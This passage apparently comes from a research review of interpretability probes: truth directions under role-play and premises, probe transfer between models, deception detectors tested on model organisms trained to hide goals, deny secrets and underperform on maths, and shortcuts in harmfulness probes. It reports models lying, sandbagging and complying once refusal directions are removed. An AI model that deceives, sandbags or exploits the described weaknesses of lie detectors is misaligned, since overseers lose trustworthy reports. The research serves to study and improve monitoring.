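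For Llama 2 7B on school science, with directions fitted on text that included premises, the most accurate probes had errors of 0.04 to 0.08 on the first pattern and more than 1.1 on the second. Their readings followed what the text asserted, even when it called ordinary scientific facts incorrect. For captions of pictures, the errors were 0.76 to 0.80 on the first pattern and 0.28 to 0.38 on the second. The probe was probably responding to the caption's content and partly ignoring the word "incorrect", much as earlier probes had ignored "not". Although the closer fit to the second pattern looks like reliance on the model's own view, the model could not see the pictures and so had no view of them.

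Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made the later layers of another model, OLMo-7B, follow assertions in the text more closely. This suggests a simple explanation for Gemma's flips. When a transcript affirms the power of chakras, the model may treat that as true and represent related claims accordingly. A person who accepted the same premises would also change their answers.

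But some of this sensitivity to context does not look like belief. When Schouten and colleagues replaced a premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence, readings along directions fitted without premises often moved about as far as with the real premise. A useful control for the chakras result would be to ask the same questions after an unrelated conversation of the same length.

They also pushed the activations of affirmed premises in Llama 2 13B towards "false" along a truth direction. The readings of answers that followed from the premises fell by at most about ten percentage points, and those of contradicted answers rose. So a claim's position along the direction partly determines the positions of later claims, which is some evidence of the use that Herrmann and Levinstein require. Researchers could try the same intervention on Gemma by pushing the earlier claims about chakras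 towards "false". If the readings of later answers were then no longer inverted, the flip would depend on how the model represents those claims, as one would expect if it were drawing conclusions from them. If the readings stayed inverted, cues about which character to play would better explain the flip.

### Does a model playing Darwin believe in the aether?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested the role-play explanation more directly. They had models play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each character, they collected false statements that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because both kinds of statement are false, truth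 value cannot explain a difference between them.

They scored each statement with a truth probe and rescaled the scores so that the average false statement got 0 and the average true one got 1. They also ran two behavioural tests. In one, they wrote a period belief as the model's own reply, then challenged it by saying that many experts disagree. In the other, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the belief.

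Some characters came from a prompt alone, and others from a list of up to 32 biographical questions and answers. The researchers also fine-tuned models on 300 answers written in character, and used Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains a model on a written description of a character and then on reflections in that character's voice. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely. They gave each retrained model a new probe, because training can rotate the truth direction. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

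| Training | Movement of false claims towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the first figure covers statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them, and the other two cover a wider set of falsehoods.

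Llama 3.3 70B seems to represent whether a claim is true largely separately from whether the character it is playing would say it. Models trained on answers in character gave in-character answers to 98% of questions about their identity, yet the scores of period beliefs moved by only 0.05. If the truth direction simply marked what the current character would assert, the score of Darwin's aether claim should have moved most of the way to 1. Sturgeon and colleagues also fitted a direction that separates claims a character would endorse from claims the character would reject, and it was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The separation is not complete, because role-play lowered the scores of period beliefs less than those of other falsehoods.

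Open Character Training is harder to interpret. Its models defended their characters' false beliefs about as often as misaligned models defended false claims, but their activations moved less than half as far. A model trained to stay in character may defend a claim when challenged, whether or not it represents the claim as true. The challenge would then partly measure how well the model stays in character. The probe may also have missed some of the change.

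Gemma's direction may have flipped while Llama's barely moved because the studies used different kinds of prompt. Lampinen and colleagues read the model's internal state at a "yes" or "no" that the model appeared to be giving, while Sturgeon and colleagues read it at the end of a plain statement. Poulis and colleagues had found that the truth directions for these two kinds of prompt are almost at right angles. But whose turn the statement is in can't matter much, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved it into the model's own turn.

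The subject matter probably contributes too. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained truth probes on uncontroversial facts from Wikipedia and then gave Llama 3.1 8B a one-sentence instruction to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. All but one of the probes remained accurate on ordinary facts, and the exception fell from 97% to 88% accuracy under the conservative instruction. The probes' readings of contested claims changed much more, even without a long conversation. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the linear probe's median probability of truth was 86% with no instruction, 98% with the liberal one and well below 50% with the conservative one. But under the conservative instruction, the probes still read many claims typical of conservatives as untrue, and the model tended not to deny climate change.

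Gemma's accuracy on chakras and consciousness was also lower than on general facts before any conversation began. The direction may have stayed correct on generic facts because they were well established or because nobody in the conversation disputed them, and the published comparison cannot separate these explanations. A more decisive test would replay a long conversation in which the model argues that the sun orbits the Earth. If the refitted direction inverted on that claim while the model could still use the correct astronomy outside the role, the direction would be tracking the character's assertions. If it inverted only on claims the model was unsure of, the simpler explanation would be that the context had changed a weakly held belief.

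### Carrying a probe to another model

The same question arises when the model changes and the inputs stay the same. Developers usually release several models built from one base model, and a probe can often be moved between them with its weights and cut-off unchanged. This is possible because their activations have the same number of entries and further training tends to leave much of the internal organisation in place.

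Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, found this continuity in attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. They scored each head by how well a probe on its output could distinguish answers supported by a given text or image from made-up ones. With different test data for each model, the scores for Vicuna-7B and its image-reading descendants correlated at 0.51 to 0.64. The correlation with Mistral-7B, an unrelated model, was 0.04 to 0.08. Mistral may still have such heads in other positions, since there is no reason to expect heads in the same position in unrelated models to do the same job.

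In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes that detect harmful requests, one on each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model, which had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. The training prompts pair harmless and harmful requests that have similar wording, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person.

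On types of prompts left out of training, the probe's AUROC on the base models was 0.88 to 0.93. Moving the probe to a distilled model changed its AUROC by −0.011 to 0.010, and moving it to a chat model changed it by −0.006 to 0.027. On a separate set of prompts, the changes ranged from −0.015 to 0.053. However, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

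A rotation of that size sounds as if it should do more damage. If the scores for each class follow a bell curve of equal width, AUROC depends on the distance d′ between the two averages, measured in widths:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In the simplest case, rotating the safety direction by an angle θ away from the probe multiplies d′ by cos θ. At 30 degrees, cos θ is 0.87, so a d′ of 2 falls to 1.73 and AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.89. The distilled models kept more separation than this calculation gives, perhaps because some of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights and so did not affect the probe's output. Directions for unrelated properties, such as prompt length, rotated by comparable amounts.

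Unrelated models need a translation between their activation spaces. Researchers run the same unlabelled texts through models A and B and fit a linear map M, plus a constant, that predicts B's activations from A's. A steering direction v found in A becomes Mv in B. A probe has to go the other way, because it needs to receive B's activations and convert them into something like A's. With N as the map from B to A, and constants left out,

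w·(N h_B) = (Nᵀw)·h_B

so the probe's weights in B are Nᵀw. No one has to label anything for model B.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested such maps on all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used the maps to transfer a refusal direction, a direction for picking correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and a sentiment probe for film reviews. Their main measure is recovery, the share of the benefit from the target model's own direction that the transferred one reproduces. If the model's own direction raises accuracy from 50% to 80% and the transferred one raises it to 74%, recovery is 80%. Negative recovery means the transferred direction did worse than no direction.

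| Text used to fit the map | Causing refusal | Removing refusal | Correct answers, ARC science questions | Correct answers, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 71% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts from the task | 102% | 82% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 78% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
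| School maths problems only | 2% | 4% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map, random direction | 1% | −1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%. When the map included task prompts, model size and family made little difference to how well refusal directions transferred. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama recovered 101% of the effect in a 70-billion-parameter one. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts brought average recovery to 102%.

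The failures have a common cause: researchers fit the map with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. If the source activations have a sum of squared deviations s along one of their main axes of variation, the fitted map keeps a share s/(s + λ) of the true correspondence along that axis, where λ is the size of the penalty. If λ is 1, an axis with s = 9 keeps 90% and one with s = 0.1 keeps 9%. Maths problems hardly vary in harmfulness, so a map fitted to them erases the refusal direction. Armstrong and colleagues computed a coverage score from this idea. Recovery of refusal averaged 99% for transfers with a score of at least 0.95 and 4% for those below 0.8.

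The map can fail on a topic even when it was fitted on questions about that topic. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but recovery on ARC was only 16%. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a proposed answer, whereas the map was fitted on questions alone.

### A shared role or a shared correlate?

A successful transfer shows that two models organise some information in corresponding ways, but not what that information is. Models trained on similar text should learn similar correlates of truth, including how plausible a sentence sounds and how closely the things it names are associated. The map between the models applies equally to directions for any of these correlates, because its mathematics doesn't depend on what a direction means.

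On the base models, the harmfulness probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sound dangerous, and on the distilled models they wrongly flagged 38% to 68%. The distilled models had preserved the signal that the probes detected, which partly reflected whether a request sounded harmful. *Rift* (2026) transfers a deception probe between small models by representing each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 shared prompts. The probe transferred across model families, but the results were mixed once the researchers controlled for length, a correlate that any two models could share.

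Refusal is better evidence of a shared role, because the direction still changes behaviour when transferred between models. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with many harmful ones, while random directions have almost no effect. But the shared role is causing refusal, and a direction could do that in every model without representing harm. Armstrong and colleagues never steered with the transferred correctness and sentiment directions, so their results show only that these properties can be read from a model's internal states.

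A direction can transfer between models better for reading than for steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) carried truthfulness and sentiment directions between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using maps fitted to neutral Wikipedia sentences. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUROC in excess of 0.5. The carried steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. This would be expected if the models shared correlates of truth more fully than they shared ways of using it. But the maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral ones, and nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. Armstrong and colleagues' maps had also lost much of the refusal effect until the fitting data included relevant prompts.

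The negation failure suggests a sharper test. Researchers could fit a truth probe only to affirmative statements in a model where such a probe ranks negated statements backwards, then transfer it to a model whose own affirmative-only probe handles negation correctly. If the map between the models covers both kinds of statement, the transferred probe should still rank negated statements backwards. It would then transfer almost perfectly on affirmative statements even though it tracks a mixture of truth and polarity.

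## How do deception probes fail, and how can anyone tell that a model was lying?

A mistaken model and a lying model can produce the same false sentence. Researchers build deception probes to catch only the lie, so the probes must detect something about the model as well as the statement, such as an intention to mislead or a belief that contradicts what the model says.

### The same statement under two instructions

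Training such a probe requires examples that differ in honesty and in as little else as possible. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used pairs of instructions for this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers take a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" and insert it twice as the model's own reply. The system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one version, and a deceptive person in the other. They discard the last five tokens of the reply, so the text breaks off at a point like "The blue whale is the", before the statement has become true or false. They then train a logistic regression on the activations from the remaining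 tokens to predict which instruction the model received. The reply has the same words in both versions, so the probe can't use them to tell the versions apart.

To score a new response of T tokens, the probe averages over the activations hₜ:

score = (1/T) Σ w·hₜ

Researchers flag the response if its score exceeds a cut-off. They set the cut-off so that they flag only 1% of replies to harmless everyday requests, a share called the false-positive rate.

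Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. They also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that detection rate only by copying what looks like an error in the released code. The published method averages the token scores within each harmless reply and sets the cut-off at the value that 1% of those averages exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and set the cut-off at the score that 1% of tokens exceed. With the cut-off corrected, detection on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

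Pooling gives a 200-token reply as much weight as twenty 10-token replies. If short harmless replies tend to score high, the pooled cut-off is too low, so it flags more than 1% of harmless replies and inflates the detection rate. Correcting the cut-off leaves AUROC unchanged.

Another weakness of instruction pairs is that the probe learns to recognise which instruction the model received, and a model told to pretend to be deceptive differs from an honest one in more than its honesty. Natarajan and colleagues found that the default probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction as deceptive. In one of their examples, the system prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who should play down bad news. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer. They suspect that the probe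 reacts when a model departs from what its role calls for, even if the role calls for a lie.

### Which lies do the probes miss?

In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published a broader test, *Liars' Bench*, with 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets. Four open models wrote all of these responses themselves, rather than having text inserted as their replies. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. The lies are about either the world or the model itself, and the prompt encourages only some of them.

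Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, list how well the benchmark's instruction-pair probe ranked responses from Llama 3.3 70B:

| Dataset | The lie | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model tries to convince the user of something false about itself | 1.00 |
| Instructed deception | It states falsehoods about the world because the prompt encourages it to | 0.95 |
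| Insider trading | It conceals from its boss that it traded on a tip | 0.93 |
| Gender secret | It denies knowing the user's gender, after training to know it and keep it secret | 0.45 |
| Harm-pressure choice | It picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it can answer | 0.41 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | It denies knowing the answer to such a question | 0.12 |

In the seventh dataset, fine-tuned models answer wrongly when a trigger appears. At the usual cut-off, the probes' balanced accuracy was near chance on most of the benchmark. A language model judging the transcripts did best overall but could not detect false denials of hazardous knowledge, because a reader can't tell from the words "I do not know the answer" whether the model knows it.

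Natarajan and colleagues asked whether different kinds of lies need different probes. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. Differences in the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the statements. They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, white lies and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

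The default probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.721 for the best all-round probe and 0.797 when the best of the 16 specialised probes was picked for each dataset. The largest gain came on a set of lies told under pressure about known facts, where the default probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, and a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

The figure of 0.797 overstates the probes' performance because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing its score on the same data. When they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also generated new test data for each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases. This is moderate support for choosing a probe to suit the expected lie. However, the probes' scores fell into only four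 groups, so they don't distinguish 16 separate phenomena. Even the best probes did much worse than those trained directly on the target data, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

### Telling a lie from an honest "I do not know"

The score of 0.12 for false denials of hazardous knowledge is so far below chance that the probe must be tracking something systematic. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found the same reversal in Mistral Small with probes whose training data included outright fabrications. Five types of probe, including a version of Bürger and colleagues' correction for negation, scored between 0.12 and 0.19 at two depths. A probe trained on half of the denial dataset and applied to the model's state after a follow-up question scored 0.94 to 0.95 on the other half. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that a fabrication and a false denial of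 dangerous knowledge have opposite internal representations.

Al Zami and colleagues' results suggest that the reversal simply depends on the layer, much as it did for negated statements. An instruction-pair probe at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.109 on these denials, but the same kind of probe at layer 40 scored 0.936.

The high score at layer 40 isn't good evidence of lie detection either. Of the 139 lies in Llama's dataset, 125 deny knowledge, and so do 135 of the 2,000 honest responses. A rule that flags every denial would catch 90% of the lies and wrongly flag 7% of the honest responses. When a detector gives only two possible scores, its AUROC is the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest responses it leaves alone:

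(0.899 + 0.933)/2 = 0.916

Random directions can also score well. Al Zami and colleagues tried 1,000, and about one in forty scored 0.926 or more. The layer-40 probe flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's cut-off.

They therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." In Llama's data, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They tested persona directions. Each direction is the average activation while the model plays deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, minus the average while it plays honest ones, such as a whistleblower. Some versions included characters who feign ignorance.

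They also built a knowledge direction without using any labelled lies:

k = mean(h | known question, denial) − mean(h | unknowable question, denial)

The model can answer the 60 known questions, while the 60 unknowable ones ask for details that were never recorded. The researchers inserted the same denials as the model's reply after every question, so the wording of the denials could not contribute to k.

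| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper end of the range for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The entries are AUROCs, and the last column gives the 97.5th percentile for random directions. Gemma's figures come from only 34 lies, and its replies shared an opening sentence but were not identical throughout.

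On the full dataset, the persona directions had mostly picked up the wording of a denial. On Llama, one of them flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials at the benchmark's cut-off. The knowledge direction did better with wording held fixed, but the lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions, so it may respond to a difference between the questions instead of to what the model knows. Its results elsewhere were uneven, with an AUROC of 0.440 on Mistral's gender secret and 0.277 on Gemma's instructed deception. That is unsurprising, since the direction detects at most whether the model knows the answer, and a model that knows the answer can still give it honestly.

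Adding the knowledge direction to the persona direction raised the mean AUROC across five of Llama's datasets only slightly, from 0.899 to 0.906. When Al Zami and colleagues set cut-offs to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

### Was the model lying at all?

All these scores assume that the labels are right. Failing to flag a response labelled as a lie is a mistake only if the model believed something other than what it said. Suppose a test has 100 responses labelled as lies and 100 labelled as honest, but the model sincerely believed what it said in 40 of the supposed lies. A perfect lie detector would flag only the other 60, giving a balanced accuracy of (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8. If none of the supposed lies were real, it would score 0.5, the same as random guessing. A detector that scored 1 in either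 case would have learned to recognise something other than lying.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that labels of deception are often unreliable. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned a reflex triggered by the name, without representing anything about what Alice will believe. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play outside. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner clearly doesn't believe it, the second explanation becomes more likely. Researchers likewise have to vary a model's circumstances and see whether its behaviour changes as a deceptive strategy would.

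Role-play creates a different problem, because an author who invents a lying character is not lying. In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it seemed to be writing fiction, since it surrounded its answer with descriptions of the agent's posture, voice and racing pulse. When newer and larger models were asked whether they would expect to see such system prompts in real use, they mostly said the prompts were unconvincing.

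A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It was then very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise under ordinary questioning, although it readily dropped the characters it played in MASK when told that it could stop role-playing. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same lasting effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case it was being honest when it called itself Qwen.

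Researchers could look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, as *Liars' Bench* does. This would settle some cases. In an early version of a harm-pressure test, the prompt demanded a single letter and Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong one, then added that it had done so deliberately to frustrate the user's goal. Its answer was a known falsehood, but hardly an attempt to deceive. This approach still requires evidence of what the model believed when it answered. Asking the model is unreliable if it is keeping up a lie, so researchers have to infer the belief from other contexts, and the Qwen example suggests that beliefs do not always carry over from one context to another.

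Errors in the answer key can also make it harder to tell whether a model lied. Cooney and colleagues had a model without the usual safety refusals check Llama's answers in the harm-pressure choice dataset. The checking model disagreed with the key for 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. The effect on detection scores is uncertain because Llama may have abandoned an answer it believed even where the key was wrong.

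### Models with verified beliefs

Researchers can try to make a model lie by fine-tuning it to have a secret and then to deny having one, but this training may not give the model the belief it is meant to lie about. Models trained to show a behaviour so that researchers can study it are called model organisms. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For several families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended.

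Another problem was that many of these organisms use Llama 3.3 70B as their base model. Before anyone had trained it to have four hidden behaviours, it falsely confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models falsely confessed on at most 2.5%.

Cooney and colleagues built their own organisms from those two Qwen models, both of which write out their reasoning before answering. They described a hidden behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions, and had another model edit them lightly. They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the results. They used seven behaviours:

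- treating the user as female while denying any knowledge of the user's gender
- treating the user as male in the same way
- deliberately failing maths questions in English
- inventing citations about AI safety
- promoting itself over other models
- deflecting requests that could increase animal suffering
- giving uncritical praise to people who appear to work for the AI company Anthropic

One combination of behaviour and base model did not lie consistently enough, which left 13 organisms.

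To verify the beliefs, they kept only responses in which the written reasoning showed clear signs of the secret. An organism might reason, for example, that it knows the user is female but should deny it. The training data included such reasoning, so a model could have learned to recite it. To check for this, they also tested the gender and maths organisms on unfamiliar tasks. One task was to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective's ending depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the intended gender in 60% of cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one, compared with 49% for a *Liars' Bench* organism that was supposed to believe the user was male. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. A model could complete many of these tasks without using its secret, so even a firmly held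 belief would not produce 100%.

Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that did not read the reasoning as text. One was an instruction-pair probe. Another, which they call Did-You-Lie, asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at its "yes" or "no". The third asks 50 unrelated yes/no questions after a response and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers. For comparison, they also tested all the detectors on models that lied about trivia because a prompt told them to. The medians were:

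| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Detectors' results on prompted lies did not predict this drop. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, detectors did better on prompted lies from more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

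The instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was still 0.75, so much of its failure came from a cut-off that no longer suited the responses. The unrelated-questions detector lost most of its ability to rank them as well.

The probes' scores also dropped for different reasons. When a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned received the gender secret in its prompt, the instruction-pair probe performed at chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it could not detect this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the same prompted secret, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later decline.

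A fourth detector, a language model that judged the full transcript including the reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The design favours this judge because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. If a model tells 100 lies and 60 are visible in its reasoning, a judge that catches 54 of those 60 and none of the others would score 90% on the visible lies, but its true detection rate would be 54%. On prompted lies from Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning first, the judge's balanced accuracy was only 0.53.

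Testing a deception probe is circular because researchers must show that the model believed the opposite of what it said before they can include a lie in the test, and this already requires some way of detecting lies. The test can therefore contain only lies that at least one method can detect. Verifying each lie by several methods would make the labels more reliable, but might restrict the test to lies that are even easier to detect.

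The probes did badly even though this selection effect should, if anything, have helped them, since a lie that the model has spelled out in its reasoning should be easier to find in its activations. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with 95% confidence. They think detectors could still plausibly serve as one auditing tool among several.

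### More varied training data

Later probes did considerably better on the same organisms. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoided the labelling problem in training by using mostly statements that contradict something earlier in the text. In a typical example, the assistant gives a false answer, the user asks whether it answered accurately, and it says yes. Any competent model should recognise the second answer as false, so the label does not depend on a secret belief. The FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. The largest probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange.

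They then tested whether these probes could detect lies about hidden goals. They used the seven behaviours on the newer Qwen model and added an eighth organism, which secretly steers some customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. After each denial, they asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". They removed the model's reasoning from the text before this comparison, but they had used that reasoning to select the lies, so the verification is still circular.

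As a baseline, they used the model's own probabilities for the two answers: log P("No") − log P("Yes"). This self-report needs no probe.

| Organism | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught at a 2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praise for Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
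| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| User is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| User is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Failing maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

In a comparison closer to Cooney and colleagues' set-up, with the reasoning left in, the new probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 on their seven behaviours, compared with 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. Simple linear probes trained on FIBS reached 0.74 to 0.86 in the deeper layers, so the more complex design accounts for part of the gain. The earlier failures were therefore partly due to the particular probes used. But at a strict cut-off, the new probe still missed more than half of the lies from most organisms, and asking the model how truthful it had been worked about as well as the probe.

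The Bird Labs organism also tests whether the probe responds to more than the words of a denial, because the organism has its secret goal only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. The probe flagged 94% of the organism's denials to enterprise customers, which were lies, but only 2% of its denials to free users, which Hollinsworth and colleagues treat as honest. This is strong evidence that the probe's reading depends on whether the goal is active. However, the denials to free users still tended to score higher than honest denials of other goals (AUROC 0.745). The probe may respond partly to the subject of the question, or the model may retain some trace of the goal with free users.

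Another of their tests addresses the possibility that a prompt has changed the model's belief. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that led it to change its answer. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. Even a model that now sincerely believes the hinted answer should recognise that "yes" is false. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the probe and the self-report both ranked these lies almost perfectly.

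The organism that fails maths questions is the hardest to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone just asks about it, so the probe would be right not to flag the denial. When they put an example of the model giving a wrong maths answer earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The example may have reminded the model of its goal. It also made the denial closer to a contradiction of the earlier text, which the probe had learned to detect.

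The model had acknowledged the goal in its reasoning before these denials, so the reasoning and the probe give conflicting evidence about what it believes. If researchers always trust the probe in such cases, they will never count a missed lie against it. They could avoid this by deciding, before they score the probe, what would show that the model holds the belief. Cooney and colleagues' unfamiliar maths questions partly provide such a test, but they test for the goal while the model is doing maths, and the goal may not be active when someone asks about it.

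## What do harmfulness probes pick up instead of harm?

Developers want to catch harmful requests before a model answers them, and a probe can do this with little extra compute because it uses activations the model computes anyway. Harmful requests are also easier to label than lies, because researchers can judge them by what the user is asking for, without first working out what the model believes. So when a harmfulness probe fails on new requests, the cause is less likely to be bad labels than a shortcut, meaning that the probe has learned a property that coincides with harm in the training prompts but is different from it.

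### Near-perfect scores on familiar datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe, a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier), on the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt. The training prompts came from one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, and the probe learned to separate the two. The probes classified new prompts from the same two datasets with over 98% accuracy.

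They then tested the probes on three unfamiliar datasets. The harmless training prompts always came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the percentage of prompts the probes classified correctly for some of the models.

| Model | Harmful training data | Same datasets | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) | Dolly (all harmless) |
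|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 84.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8 | 7.5 | 11.9 | 90.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 | 87.6 |

HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a score of 29.5% means that the probe missed 70.5% of them. A cut-off set too high could explain part of this, because the probe would then classify almost everything as harmless. But it can't fully explain the failures, because the Gemma 27B probe in the third row flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts. About a tenth of the Dolly prompts therefore scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, and moving the cut-off wouldn't change that order.

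The models themselves did much better when asked directly. Wang and colleagues had three of them classify the same kinds of prompt, and each got at least 96.5% of the HarmBench and AdvBench prompts right.

### Phrasing and trigger words

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which count words and short word sequences and have no access to the model. These were 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar datasets, and mostly above 95%. Even a probe on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, reached 94% to 98%. A test on familiar datasets therefore can't distinguish a probe that detects harm from one that detects vocabulary. This is a problem for papers like *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which concludes from high scores on three benchmarks that a model's hidden states contain linearly separable safety information.

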